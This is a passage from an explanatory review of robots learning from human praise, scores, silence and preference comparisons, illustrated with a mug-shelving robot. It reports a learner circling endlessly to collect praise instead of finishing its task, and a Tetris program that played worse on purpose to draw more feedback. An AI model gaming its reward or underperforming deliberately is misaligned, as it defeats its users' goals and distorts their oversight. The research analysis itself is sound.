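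In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found the same generosity in two earlier experiments, where 45 of 46 trainers gave more reward than punishment in total. Eight of these trainers were teaching Tetris programs that couldn't clear ten lines a game.

Suppose the mug owner gives +1 for every sensible movement and +5 when the mug reaches the lower shelf, which ends the episode. If the robot finds a loop of movements that earns +1 at every step, the return from staying in that loop forever is

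$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

| Discount factor γ | Return from circling forever | Return from finishing now | Better choice for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | Finish |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | Finish |
| 0.75 | 4 | 5 | Finish |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | Circle |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5 | Circle |
| 1 | No limit | 5 | Circle |

Finishing gives the higher return only if γ is below 0.8. This threshold doesn't depend on the distance to the shelf, provided that each step on the way also earns +1. If γ is above 0.8, the robot behaves worse as it gets better at learning, as happened with the reward that led to chipped mugs.

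A real owner would object when the arm turned back, but perhaps not strongly enough. If the owner gives three thumbs-ups as the mug approaches the shelf and one thumbs-down as it retreats, the four-step loop earns +2, or 0.5 per step. At γ = 0.99, circling is worth about 50, ten times as much as shelving the mug. To remove the incentive completely, the owner would have to punish each retreat as heavily as they had praised the approach.

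Knox and Stone recruited people online to teach a simulated robot to reach a goal at least 19 moves away in a small grid. They analysed 42 trainers, divided among five discount factors from 0 to 1. The robots reached the goal less often as the discount factor rose. For 35 of the 42 trainers, the reward model fitted to their scores contained at least one loop of moves whose rewards added up to more than zero, so a robot maximising the plain sum of those rewards would never have reached the goal. Such loops appeared even for half of the trainers who punished more than they praised.

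At high discount factors (γ = 0.99 and γ = 1), most trainers tried to adapt by giving more punishment than reward, so the preference for praise isn't fixed. But many of their robots still failed to reach the goal. In another test, the researchers trained new programs, using different values of γ, on scores that 19 people had given while training a simulated car to climb a hill. At γ = 0.99, the programs performed as badly as possible with 18 of the 19 sets of scores, and at γ = 1 with all 19. But these people had originally trained a program with γ = 0, and might have scored one with a higher γ differently.

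Making every reward negative would remove the loops, because circling would always lower the robot's total reward. Knox and Stone reject this because the robot would then learn to end episodes as quickly as possible, and dropping the mug ends an episode faster than shelving it. Amin and colleagues give their laundry and espresso robots −1 per step, but avoid this problem by adding a large penalty for failed episodes. However, somebody has to decide which episodes failed, and the person at home can no longer teach simply by praising good movements.

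Knox and Stone's remedy is to treat the end of one episode as the beginning of the next, so the robot can still earn praise after reaching the goal. Suppose shelving a mug takes ten steps, nine worth +1 and the last worth +5. Repeating the whole task earns an average of 1.4 per step, compared with 1 for circling. With this change, robots in the grid did about equally well at every discount factor below 1.

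This worked because the program could update its estimates for all 30 squares of the grid about 40 times per move. In a kitchen, a program can't do this for every possible situation. When the researchers concentrated the updates on situations near the robot's current position, the median number of moves before it first reached the goal rose from 70 to 250. They suspect that praise made familiar squares look better than unvisited ones, whose estimates were still zero, so the robot stayed where it had already been praised.

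### Treating each score as a full verdict

Knox and Stone had earlier developed TAMER, a method that does not add up future rewards. They assumed that a person who praises an action has already considered where it leads. The program therefore treats the person's score as covering both the action and its consequences, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0.

TAMER first matches each score with the actions it probably concerned, allowing for the person's reaction time. It then fits a reward model *R̂*(*s*, *a*) to these scores, and the robot chooses the action with the highest prediction:

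$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{R}(s, a')$$

In the mug example, the robot predicts a score of 5 for the last movement onto the shelf and at most 1 for turning back, so it finishes. Learning also becomes easier, because predicting a person's next score is ordinary supervised learning and doesn't involve estimates built on other estimates. Other researchers had also used lower values of γ without explaining why. The chat-room agent Cobot used γ = 0.7, while programs that learn from a programmed reward rarely use less than 0.9.

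The robot learns which actions the person approves of but not what they are for. If a bowl blocks the usual route to the lower shelf, the praise for that route doesn't help the robot find another. Knox and Stone tested this by blocking the shortest path in the version of the grid in which rewards continued after the goal. Of the 19 robots that had learned the task with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, 9 still reached the goal, but none of those trained with γ below 0.9 did. A TAMER trainer has to teach the detour as well, which Knox and Stone say forces people to "micromanage" the robot.

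TAMER also fails if people praise the wrong actions. If the owner has praised the robot for moving right in one place and for moving left in the place just to the right, the robot will go back and forth between the two, even though it doesn't add up future rewards.

*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) tested TAMER under excessive praise in Wumpus World, a small grid with holes, a monster and a treasure. When two-thirds of the feedback was positive, TAMER never scored above −18 in ten episodes. A modified version, which sometimes turned praise into punishment when the person seemed too generous, scored higher but stayed below zero. When half the feedback was positive, the modified version again outscored TAMER and had a positive score by the sixth episode. With ideal feedback, the two performed identically.

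These results come from only three trials. The modification also needs the environment's own reward to check whether a person's praise is deserved. The mug robot has no such reward for its choice of shelf, and if it had one, it wouldn't need the owner's scores.

Eggers and colleagues also tested whether people are more lenient with a cute robot. They asked 14 people to score recordings of a robot that had either large, low-set eyes or small, high ones. The average ratio of positive to negative feedback was 2.65 with the cute face and 1.71 with the other. The difference was not statistically significant by the usual threshold (*p* = 0.061), so the data do not establish the statistical effect of cuteness that the paper reports.

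### Praise for a beginner, blame for an expert

TAMER still assumes that an action deserves the same score whoever performs it, but human teachers adjust their scores to the learner. A piano teacher may praise a beginner for a performance that would be disappointing from an advanced pupil.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. They told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Participants scored every step on a slider from −50 for severe punishment to +50 for generous reward.

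The dog's behaviour was in fact programmed in advance. Each dog behaved at its assigned level for two episodes, then took the detour in the third. The first step of that third episode was the same in all three groups, but its median score was +24 for the formerly bad dog, −23.5 for the alright one and −18 for the good one. A fixed reward function can't both reward and punish the same step in the same place.

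This way of scoring can be useful. Suppose the mug owner rates the upper shelf 0, the middle shelf 0.6 and the lower shelf 1. The advantage of a choice is its value minus the average value of the robot's current choices.

| Shelf | Value to the owner | Advantage while the robot nearly always uses the upper shelf | Advantage once it nearly always uses the lower shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0 | 0 | −1 |
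| Middle | 0.6 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Lower | 1 | +1 | 0 |

An owner who scores by advantage judges each action against the robot's current behaviour. The owner at first praises the robot for using the middle shelf because that is an improvement, but later punishes it for the same choice because it has become a step backwards. Praise for using the lower shelf fades as the robot adopts it, so the owner can eventually stop giving feedback.

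MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. Ordinary policy gradient methods have to estimate the advantage of an action. COACH uses the person's score *f* in its place:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

θ is the policy's parameters and α is the step size. A positive score makes the action more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and if the person gives no score, nothing changes.

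The researchers show that COACH converges to a local optimum if the scores equal, on average, the action's advantage under the robot's current policy. The scores may also include an extra amount that depends on the situation but not on the action. An owner who scores everything half a point too high therefore adds noise but no bias, while one who scores only mistakes too high biases the result. Under these conditions, each update follows, on average, the gradient of the owner's discounted return, as in other policy gradient methods.

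So COACH's guarantee covers a changing score only if it changes in exactly the right way. The local optimum may still fall short of the owner's standard, like the worse route around the kettle, and the guarantee doesn't limit how many presses it takes to get there. MacGlashan and colleagues concede that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the robot to know its exact policy. People instead estimate the policy from what they see, and the mug owner sees one choice a day.

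The dog experiment suggests that people don't score exactly by advantage. The alright dog always took the detour, so the advantage of taking it again was zero, but participants punished it about as much as they punished the good dog for getting worse. Perhaps they expected some improvement after two rounds of training. The experiment shows that scores depend on what the learner did before, but it gives much weaker support to the formula COACH needs.

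COACH did work quickly on a real robot. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled TurtleBot five behaviours, such as following a ball or going back and forth between a ball and a cylinder. Each took less than two minutes, including time to check the result. But this setup had advantages that a VLA with an untrained owner lacks. The robot chose among only five movements, made a new choice every 33 milliseconds, and used image features that the researchers had designed by hand for the ball and cylinder. Its trainer also understood the algorithm.

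The same trainer had less success with TAMER, which learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two built from several parts. It also unlearned behaviour that was being rewarded. The trainer first taught the TurtleBot to stay still near the ball by giving many quick rewards, and later gave a single reward for staying, after which the robot drove off. TAMER had lowered its estimate of the value of staying because the single reward was smaller than that estimate. For example, if staying has an estimated score of 5 and moving has 4, a single reward of +1 at a step size of 0.3 lowers the estimate for staying to 3.8, and the robot moves. With COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

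### Does silence mean yes or no?

Owners often give no feedback. Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* that if a program counts this silence as 0, it is unclear how the robot should respond. Zero is better than −1, so perhaps the robot should continue, but it is worse than +1, so perhaps it should try something else.

Counting silence as 0 can undo successful training. Suppose the mug robot gives the lower shelf an estimated score of 1 and the middle shelf 0.5, and the satisfied owner stops pressing. At a step size of 0.2, four silent evenings reduce the lower shelf's estimate to 0.41, and the robot switches to the middle one. Ignoring silence prevents this, but it discards information when silence has a consistent meaning.

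The group's fuller account, *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), shows that the meaning of silence depends on the person. Volunteers taught a virtual dog to chase away rats that approached from different sides. In 125 of 227 training sessions, they usually rewarded correct moves and stayed silent about mistakes. In 93, they usually responded to both. In six, they mainly punished mistakes and stayed silent about correct moves, and in the other three they rarely responded.

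The researchers deliberately recruited some dog trainers, who often learn to reward good behaviour and ignore bad. Among paid online workers, about 86% of the sessions counted had frequent use of both reward and punishment, and only 11% relied mainly on reward. A robot maker therefore can't interpret a lack of feedback the same way for all its customers.

Loftin and colleagues describe each trainer by how likely they are to stay silent after a correct action, to stay silent after a mistake, and to misjudge an action. Suppose the mug robot gives its choice a 50% chance of being right, and its owner misjudges one action in 20. If the owner stays silent after 10% of the actions they think correct and 90% of those they think wrong, one silence lowers the probability that the choice was right to 14%. If those percentages are reversed, one silence raises it to 86%. If the owner is equally likely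 to stay silent in both cases, it stays at 50%.

Their algorithm SABL makes this calculation for a known set of habits. A version called I-SABL also infers the habits during training, from how the person responds in situations where explicit scores have already revealed the right action. In a test with volunteers, I-SABL learned the complete task in half of the sessions, significantly more often than a version of SABL that ignored silence. In an earlier test, that simpler version learned the complete task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two methods that averaged numerical rewards. Better use of explicit scores therefore brought a large gain even without learning from silence.

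The dog could be in only 12 situations, with four possible moves in each, and volunteers watched it continuously. A household robot also has to allow for an owner who isn't looking. If the first owner in the example is out of the room 70% of the time, a single silence lowers the probability only from 50% to 44%. A robot that could detect whether its owner was watching would avoid much of this loss of information, but the owner would give up some privacy.

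### Late presses and changing ratings

When people do press a button, they are late. MacGlashan and colleagues give a typical delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds between an event and the feedback about it. An arm moving at half a metre per second covers 10 to 40 centimetres in that time. If the shelves are 30 centimetres apart, a thumbs-up for passing one shelf may arrive when the arm is level with the next.

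TAMER spreads each score over the actions within a window of likely delays. In their grid, Knox and Stone used a window from 0.15 to 0.4 seconds before the press. On the TurtleBot, COACH applied each score to the action six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds, and gave older actions smaller and smaller shares. Both corrections rely on an average delay, so a distracted owner can still reward the wrong movement. An owner who rates the whole episode afterwards avoids the timing problem, but then the program has to work out which of a thousand movements was responsible for the rating.

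People also disagree with themselves. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, showed 90 online workers 200 short clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers rated each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The last 100 clips were identical to the first 100, but the researchers didn't tell the workers this.

| Type of rating | How closely the two ratings had to match | Share of clips on which people agreed with themselves |
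|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Exactly | 76.3% |
| 0 to 10 | Exactly | 25.2% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 1 point | 58.2% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 2 points | 77.7% |

In a simple model, a person has a fixed opinion of every clip but sometimes presses the wrong button at random. An agreement rate of 76.3% would then mean that about 14% of presses are mistakes. If the robot succeeds half the time, each thumbs-up or thumbs-down would carry about 0.42 bits of information instead of 1. Taking the majority of three independent ratings would reduce the errors to about 5%, but would triple the mug owner's work.

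That 14% is probably too high for the choice of shelf, which is easier to judge than a few centimetres of arm movement. When the virtual dog only had to run in the right direction, Loftin and colleagues estimated error rates of 8.5% among volunteers and 3.4% in one group of paid workers. Some volunteers blamed their mistakes on the buttons or their own timing.

Averaging doesn't remove a change in standards. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the average ratings of 74 of the 90 participants shifted noticeably between the two identical halves, upwards for 48 and downwards for 26. The typical participant's rating pattern also differed significantly from those of 58% of the others when the ratings were good-or-bad, and from those of 84% when they were numbers. If a manufacturer pools ratings from many homes, the program may wrongly classify a strict owner's robot as a bad one.

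Random errors do less damage than these systematic ones. If every press has a 14% chance of being wrong, a correct action still averages +0.72 and a mistake −0.72, so the robot needs more scores but will learn the right action with enough of them. More scores of the same kind won't correct a program that misreads hints, treats silence the wrong way or lets the robot accumulate praise by repeating a loop of actions.

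*Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020) examines errors in feedback that people don't give deliberately. A robot arm had to learn which movement to make for each of four hand gestures. The person wore electrodes that recorded brain activity, and a program looked for error-related potentials, signals that can appear when someone sees a robot make a mistake. The robot received a reward of −0.25 if the program detected one and +1 if it didn't. The person doesn't have to press anything, but the program can miss a real signal or detect one that isn't there.

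Suppose the error detector misses 30% of the robot's mistakes and raises a false alarm after 10% of correct movements. Mistakes then earn a small positive reward on average, +0.125, compared with +0.875 for correct movements. The robot can still learn the right movement by comparing the two. Gestures can also introduce errors. If the sensor records "left" as "right" and the robot moves right, the person's brain may register an error even though the robot responded correctly to the recorded gesture. Some participants also changed how they made a gesture during the experiment without noticing.

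Despite these errors, the robot learned successfully with every participant except one, with whom it failed when it started without prior knowledge. Kim and colleagues found that prior knowledge helped the robot settle on the right movements sooner, but that a robot without it was less affected when the meaning of the gestures changed during training. The mug robot is like the robot with prior knowledge, because it has years of practice with the upper shelf.

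## Do users end up giving more feedback?

A robot that learns slowly needs more feedback, but users don't have to provide it. The amount the algorithm needs is separate from the amount the system asks for and the amount people volunteer. Suppose the mug robot needs 510 thumbs-downs before it uses the lower shelf half the time. Its maker may have programmed it to ask for one rating a week, and its owner may press the button thirty times on the first evening and never again.

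A robot that learns slowly needs more feedback by definition. Its maker decides how often it asks, and can have it ask after every mug or let an algorithm choose the moment. How much feedback people volunteer is an empirical question. An owner who sees no change might press the feedback button more often, as people do with a lift button, or might decide that it does nothing. The studies that come closest to an answer changed how the learner behaved, what it displayed or how often it asked. None of them changed only the speed of learning and counted the presses.

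### Lessons with no visible result

People who teach other people expect the pupil to change during the lesson, but robots often learn later, or by amounts too small to see. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) argues that this mismatch makes teaching less efficient. It proposes a scale of coupling, meaning how closely the robot's updates follow the teaching.

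| Position on the scale | When the robot learns | How this would look in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| No coupling | Never | The robot ignores the buttons |
| Singular coupling | Once, after the teaching is over | The owner rates a whole evening's mugs, and one update follows overnight |
| Iterative coupling | Several times during the teaching | The robot updates after every mug |
| Step coupling | Continuously | The policy changes while the arm is still moving |

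Hybrid systems combine several learning processes. A robot might adjust its grip continuously but learn which shelf to use only overnight.

Dallas and colleagues place each system on the scale twice, once by when its updates happen and once by when the teacher first sees a sign of them. A mug robot that updates after every thumbs-down has iterative coupling by the first measure. But if it follows a habit 99% of the time and each press lowers that rate by only 0.002 percentage points, its owner sees no change, so it has no coupling by the second.

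The clearest evidence that people put in more effort when they can't see what a learner has learned comes from a study in which some participants had to give all their demonstrations before the learner began to train. They repeated themselves, took longer and reported a higher mental workload than participants whose learner trained during the teaching and asked for particular examples. Dallas and colleagues attribute the repetition partly to participants not being shown what the learner had already learned. In another study, a robot that changed its position between demonstrations led people to attach more importance to variety, even though it learned nothing until the teaching was over.

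People also exaggerate their movements and change their timing for a robot. Dallas and colleagues found this in studies of robots that followed a script, so the teachers' effort had no effect on what the robots did later. The robots' eye movements and other responses made them look attentive. These studies support the idea that slow learning draws more feedback, but less strongly than they may seem to, because the teachers were responding to robots that appeared to be learning. An owner whose robot puts the mug on the upper shelf every evening doesn't get the impression that it is learning.

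The review is also small. Dallas and colleagues kept 20 of the 195 works cited in Baraka and colleagues' survey of human-interactive robot learning. They describe this as a trial of the scale, not a systematic review. None of the 20 systems had true step coupling. Much of the evidence on repetition concerns demonstrations, which take far more work than pressing a button. It shows that people waste effort when they can't see what a robot has learned, but not that they'll press a button more often for months.

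### A learner that misbehaves on purpose

If people respond to poor performance with more feedback, a learner could get more feedback by performing badly. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues tested this with programs that used TAMER to learn Tetris from scores people gave them.

A preliminary experiment compared 27 people who knew they were training the program with 30 who believed they were only criticising a recording, which their feedback couldn't affect. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and a Bayesian comparison favoured "no difference" by more than four to one. Most of the researchers had expected the trainers to give much less feedback once the program played reasonably well. But participants may simply have been following the instructions, which told them which key to press after a good or bad move.

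In the main experiment, Knox and colleagues divided 79 people into three groups and told them to reward or punish the program only when they felt it was necessary. In one group, the program always made the move it predicted would score highest. In another, it chose worse moves when its trainer gave feedback less often. It reacted almost immediately, because after steady feedback, a single piece placed without any lowered its measure of recent feedback from 1 to 0.2. In the third group, the program made worse moves at times set by a different trainer's record, so its lapses did not depend on the participant's own behaviour.

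Across all participants, the groups didn't differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. The researchers then looked only at people whose programs had learned to clear more than ten lines a game. Among these, the 10 whose program reacted to their silence gave feedback more often than the 16 with an ordinary program, but the difference was only marginally significant (*p* < 0.1). This comparison also leaves out everyone whose training had gone less well.

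Across all participants, programs that misbehaved ended up playing significantly worse than programs that always made their best move. Knox and colleagues suggest that the scores for bad moves may have helped the program tell poor moves from terrible ones, when it needed to tell good moves from the best. The bad moves may also have frustrated the trainers.

The experiment is an imperfect model of a slow-learning robot. The reactive program got worse when its trainer stopped giving feedback and better when the feedback resumed, so people could see the harm in stopping. A slow learner behaves much as before, whatever its owner does. An incidental result is more relevant to slow learners. When the researchers removed the participants with poorly trained programs, the frequency of feedback was generally higher in all three groups, so people whose training failed had tended to give less feedback.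 It's unclear which caused which, since too little feedback can make training fail and failure can discourage a trainer.

### Plenty at first, little later

Studies more consistently find that feedback declines. *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016) reports that in earlier TAMER studies people gave "copious feedback early in training but very sparsely thereafter". In the paper's own study, 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum trained a program to play Infinite Mario, a jumping and running game. Feedback rose at first and then dropped steeply, whether or not trainers could see how their program's performance compared with that of other trainers' programs.

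That competitive information increased feedback from the museum's visitors during roughly the first 1,000 moves, but it didn't prevent the later decline. It also led to significantly better play (*p* = 0.035) and helped the best trainers most.

Feedback may have declined because people stopped once the program was playing well, which is what a robot maker would hope for. They may also have been bored, or wanted to see the rest of the museum. The record of presses doesn't show which reason applied. The difference matters a great deal for a robot that learns slowly, because an owner who stops out of boredom leaves its training unfinished.

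In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues tried to keep people involved by showing them more about the learner. Participants trained a Tetris program over the internet as often as they liked for seven days, which is closer to living with a household robot than a single laboratory visit is. Of the 51 people in the analysis, 16 saw only the game, 16 also saw a bar chart of how many lines the program had cleared in each game, and 19 saw a chart of how uncertain the program was about each move. The program calculated its uncertainty from how much the current position differed from positions that had already received feedback.

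| Display | Moves in training, compared with no display | Feedback, compared with no display | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 926.5 |
| Performance | +565% | +165% | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | +274% | +390% | 645.1 |

Both displays significantly increased total feedback, but seemingly in different ways. People who saw the performance chart made 2.65 times as many presses as people with no chart, but these were spread across 6.65 times as many moves, so on these averages they gave about 60% less feedback per move. They gave more in total because they stayed much longer. People who saw the uncertainty chart gave about 30% more feedback per move and also stayed longer. Their feedback still declined, but much more slowly than in the other groups.

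The group that gave the most feedback ended up with the worst programs on average, and the group with the performance chart had the best. Neither differed significantly from the group with no chart, so chance could explain these results. Li and colleagues suggest the differences might be real because people who saw the uncertainty chart gave feedback in a much wider range of positions, including badly stacked ones. These people may have been trying to shrink the bar instead of teaching good play. Similarly, the owner of a mug robot that displayed its uncertainty might start rating how it carries teaspoons.

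The learning algorithm was the same in all three groups, so the amount of feedback people volunteered could rise almost fivefold with no change in how the program learned from each score. The experiment gives robot makers a way to get more feedback, but it also shows that a large volume of feedback does not by itself mean that a program learns slowly.

### When the learner ignores its teacher

Owners can react badly when a robot seems to ignore them. The best evidence comes from experiments in which people told a program what to do next, so it concerns instructions more than rewards.

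In *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues ran two experiments, with 24 and 30 people, in which participants used the arrow keys to guide characters through a Minecraft maze. Each person trained four programs. One followed each instruction for a single step, another followed each for five steps, a third waited two seconds before it acted on them, and the last followed instructions only 60% of the time. Participants could stop when they were satisfied or too frustrated to continue.

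In the experiment with 24 people, participants gave less advice to programs they met in the second half of the session, which the researchers attribute to tiredness or loss of interest. The exception was the unreliable program, which people kept advising even when it came in the second half. But it also frustrated them much more than the other programs did, and they rated its intelligence and performance lower.

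This is the closest we have to direct evidence that people give more feedback when a learner doesn't respond. Part of the effect probably comes from the task itself. If a program obeys six instructions in ten, a person must press a key 1.7 times on average for each instruction it follows, and must keep pressing until the character gets through the maze. The mug owner doesn't have to keep giving feedback, because moving a mug on the upper shelf by hand takes a few seconds.

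When participants explained what had frustrated them, 67% in one experiment and 50% in the other mentioned whether the program followed their advice, while 33% and 47% mentioned how quickly it responded. Srivastava and colleagues were extending an earlier study by Krening and Feigh, which had also linked satisfaction to quick responses and obedience. In that earlier study, people could see the whole maze, and they consistently rated the program with the two-second delay worst. When Srivastava and colleagues hid part of the maze and added water hazards, the same delay caused the least frustration, perhaps because it gave people time to think. People evidently tolerate a short delay in some circumstances, but these experiments did not test waits of a night or a year and a half.

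A program can annoy users less by making better use of each instruction. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) tested a method that keeps a program moving in the direction a person has advised. It earned higher total rewards and frustrated people less than Policy Shaping, an established method for learning from people.

How long people keep helping also depends on whether they score or instruct. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) asked 20 university students to help a simulated car build up enough speed to climb a hill. Ten judged the car's latest action as right or wrong. The other ten told it to accelerate left or right, and it always did so. Each student helped for one episode and could stop when they got tired or thought the car had learned.

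Students who gave instructions gave feedback on more than twice as many steps as students who gave judgements. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.037), although the groups were tiny. They also gave feedback on almost twice the share of steps on which they could have helped, but the evidence for this difference is weaker (*p* = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues count it as significant only because they set an unusually lenient threshold of 0.1146, which is exactly the *p*-value of another result in the paper.

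The other result is that students who gave instructions thought the car followed their advice better. They could see it carry out an instruction at once, while a judgement only added or subtracted a point in the program's calculations. This fits the view that people help for longer when their help has a visible effect. But the two tasks also differed in other ways. Students judging an action had to watch what the car had just done and react within half a second, whereas those giving instructions could follow a simple rule. Both groups reported much the same satisfaction, and most students in each were content with how much time they had spent.

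### Asking for more

A maker who can't rely on people to volunteer feedback can ask for it. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) compared volunteered and requested feedback in virtual reality. Participants sorted coloured objects in a simulated workshop while a humanoid robot brought and removed crates. They could give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for whether the robot was keeping enough distance from people and other robots. One group could open the rating window whenever they liked. For the other group, it appeared after every third crate the robot delivered to the conveyor belt.

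The session lasted up to 15 minutes, and the analysis covered 44 people. Those who were prompted gave 9.2 judgements on average, compared with 5.2 for those who had to volunteer them. The researchers had excluded four other people who gave no feedback. If all four were in the group without prompts, including them would lower that group's average to about 4.5.

Prompting produced no credible difference in mental workload or in the time people spent on each rating. That is encouraging, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall in workload. The experiment also covered only nine questions in a quarter of an hour, so it provides little evidence about what happens over weeks. Bignold and colleagues cite earlier work in which people became bored and frustrated when a learner asked them too many questions, and some said they had stopped thinking about their answers.

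The prompted judgements were less informative. On average, 93% of them were positive, compared with 78% of the volunteered ones. The volunteered judgements also agreed much better with a questionnaire participants filled in after the session about how safe they had felt. Coroiu and colleagues think a prompt can come too late to capture a worrying moment, because people then judge what has just happened. They also point out that the prompts appeared when the robot had successfully finished a delivery, which may have made people more generous. The wording of the question could have mattered too, since the robot always stopped before a collision and its distance was in that sense sufficient.

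The entropy formula from earlier suggests that 76% more presses may have brought no more information. With prompts, 93% of judgements were positive, so each carried at most 0.37 bits. Without prompts, 78% were positive, and each carried at most 0.76 bits. Multiplying by the average number of judgements gives about 3.4 bits per person with prompts and 4.0 without. The calculation is rough because it uses group averages.

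The robot in this experiment followed ordinary navigation software and did not learn from the ratings, so the result shows how prompting affects people, not whether it helps retrain a robot. Long-term evidence is also scarce in the review Coroiu and colleagues carried out alongside the experiment. Of 199 publications from 2020 to 2025, they kept 20 that measured effects on both the robot and the person. Eight of these counted the feedback people gave, but only one examined its timing, and half were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants.

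### When the feedback runs out

If people give less feedback each time they sit down to teach, the total has a limit. Suppose the mug owner spends the first session giving 40 judgements, all of them thumbs-downs for the upper shelf, and gives half as many in each later session. However long this continues, the total never exceeds

$$40 + 20 + 10 + 5 + \dots = \frac{40}{1 - \tfrac{1}{2}} = 80$$

Under the simple learning rule described earlier, a 90% habit takes about 51 thumbs-downs to fall to even odds, and a 99% habit takes about 510. The owner gives the 51st during the second session but never reaches the 510th.

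Halving is an assumption. Feedback fell steeply in the studies, but at different speeds. A committed owner might persist for longer, though Cobot's users gave it an average of only twelve rewards and punishments each in five months. The next table shows what happens if the owner starts with 40 judgements and loses interest more slowly.

| Feedback in each session, compared with the one before | Limit on the total | 51 judgements reached | 510 judgements reached |
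|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | Session 2 | Never |
| 80% | 200 | Session 2 | Never |
| 90% | 400 | Session 2 | Never |
| 95% | 800 | Session 2 | Session 20 |
| 100% | No limit | Session 2 | Session 13 |

The owner's feedback can reach a total of 510 only if it falls by less than 8% from one session to the next. A maker could instead try to raise the starting level. When feedback halves each session, the total can't exceed 80. If prompting increased every session's feedback by as much as it did in the virtual workshop, that limit would rise to about 140. An increase as large as the one from the uncertainty display would raise it to about 390, which is still below 510.

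The calculation treats the owner's patience and the robot's progress as independent, but the two would probably affect each other. After the first 40 thumbs-downs, the robot that began at 90% uses the upper shelf only about 70% of the time, so its owner can see progress and has a reason to continue. The robot that began at 99% still uses the upper shelf 98.8% of the time after all 80. It now picks the lower shelf about once in 84 mugs instead of once in 100, and nobody in the kitchen would notice the difference.

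## Can fewer human judgements be enough?

The owner whose interest halved with every session gave at most 80 judgements, while the plain learning rule needed 510. A program that needs fewer judgements could close that gap without requiring more patience from the owner. Researchers have trained models to supply judgements in the owner's place, had robots request a judgement only when it should help, and tried to learn more from each one. These methods often reduce the number of judgements needed, but they reduce the number of episodes much less, and most of the evidence comes from simulated users.

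### A model that judges for the owner

A reward model can learn from comparisons. The owner watches two clips, A and B, and picks the better one. The model predicts a reward for every moment, adds these up to a total *R̂* for each clip, and converts the totals into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{B preferred to A}) = \frac{e^{\hat R(B)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}}$$

Suppose the model gives a total of 1 to a clip in which the robot puts the mug on the upper shelf and 0 to a clip in which it uses the lower shelf. The model then predicts that the owner will pick the upper shelf with a probability of 2.72/(2.72 + 1), or 73%. The owner picks the lower one, so the training program adjusts the model to make that choice more likely. If the lower shelf's total were 3 higher than the upper shelf's, the predicted probability of that choice would be 95%. The prediction depends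 only on the difference between the totals, so a comparison can't show whether both clips were good or both were bad.

If 50 comparisons were enough to teach the model about the shelves, it could score all later practice, and an owner who could give only 80 judgements would have more than enough. The robot would still need the nearly 300 episodes that the plain rule takes to reach even odds, which is about two and a half hours of practice at thirty seconds per episode.

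Much of this work starts from PEBBLE, which Lee, Smith and Abbeel published in 2021. The robot first practises without any reward, to produce varied behaviour worth comparing. It then learns a reward model and a policy together. Whenever the reward model changes, the rewards attached to old episodes go out of date, so the program rescores all of them. One evening of human comparisons can therefore change what the robot learns from a year of stored mug episodes, without the robot collecting new ones.

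An owner would not want a robot to practise without a reward around their glasses, but a robot that skips this practice has few different behaviours for the owner to compare. If it uses the upper shelf 99% of the time, two episodes picked at random show different shelves only about 2% of the time. In the other 98% of comparisons, both episodes show the same shelf, so the robot learns nothing about which shelf the owner wants. Choosing pairs deliberately solves this only if the robot has stored at least one episode with the lower shelf.

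*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) lists several successors that tackle such problems. RUNE (2022) rewards the robot for exploring where several reward models disagree. QPA (2024) matches its questions to the current policy, because a question can look informative without helping the policy improve. RIME (2024) filters out answers that are probably mistaken. MTPL (2025) also learns from answers that rate two clips as equally good.

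Some newer methods hand most or all of the comparisons to another model. ROVED, from *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026), has a small vision-language model label the pairs and refers selected ones to a person or a larger model. According to the paper, rewards from such small models are often too coarse and noisy for precise handling. RL-VLM-F, a 2024 method that *VLM-AR3L* (2026) uses for comparison, trains its reward function on a vision-language model's choices between pairs of observations. *SPEAR* (2026) also uses a vision-language model to make the choices, but first predicts which pairs the model will be able to tell apart.

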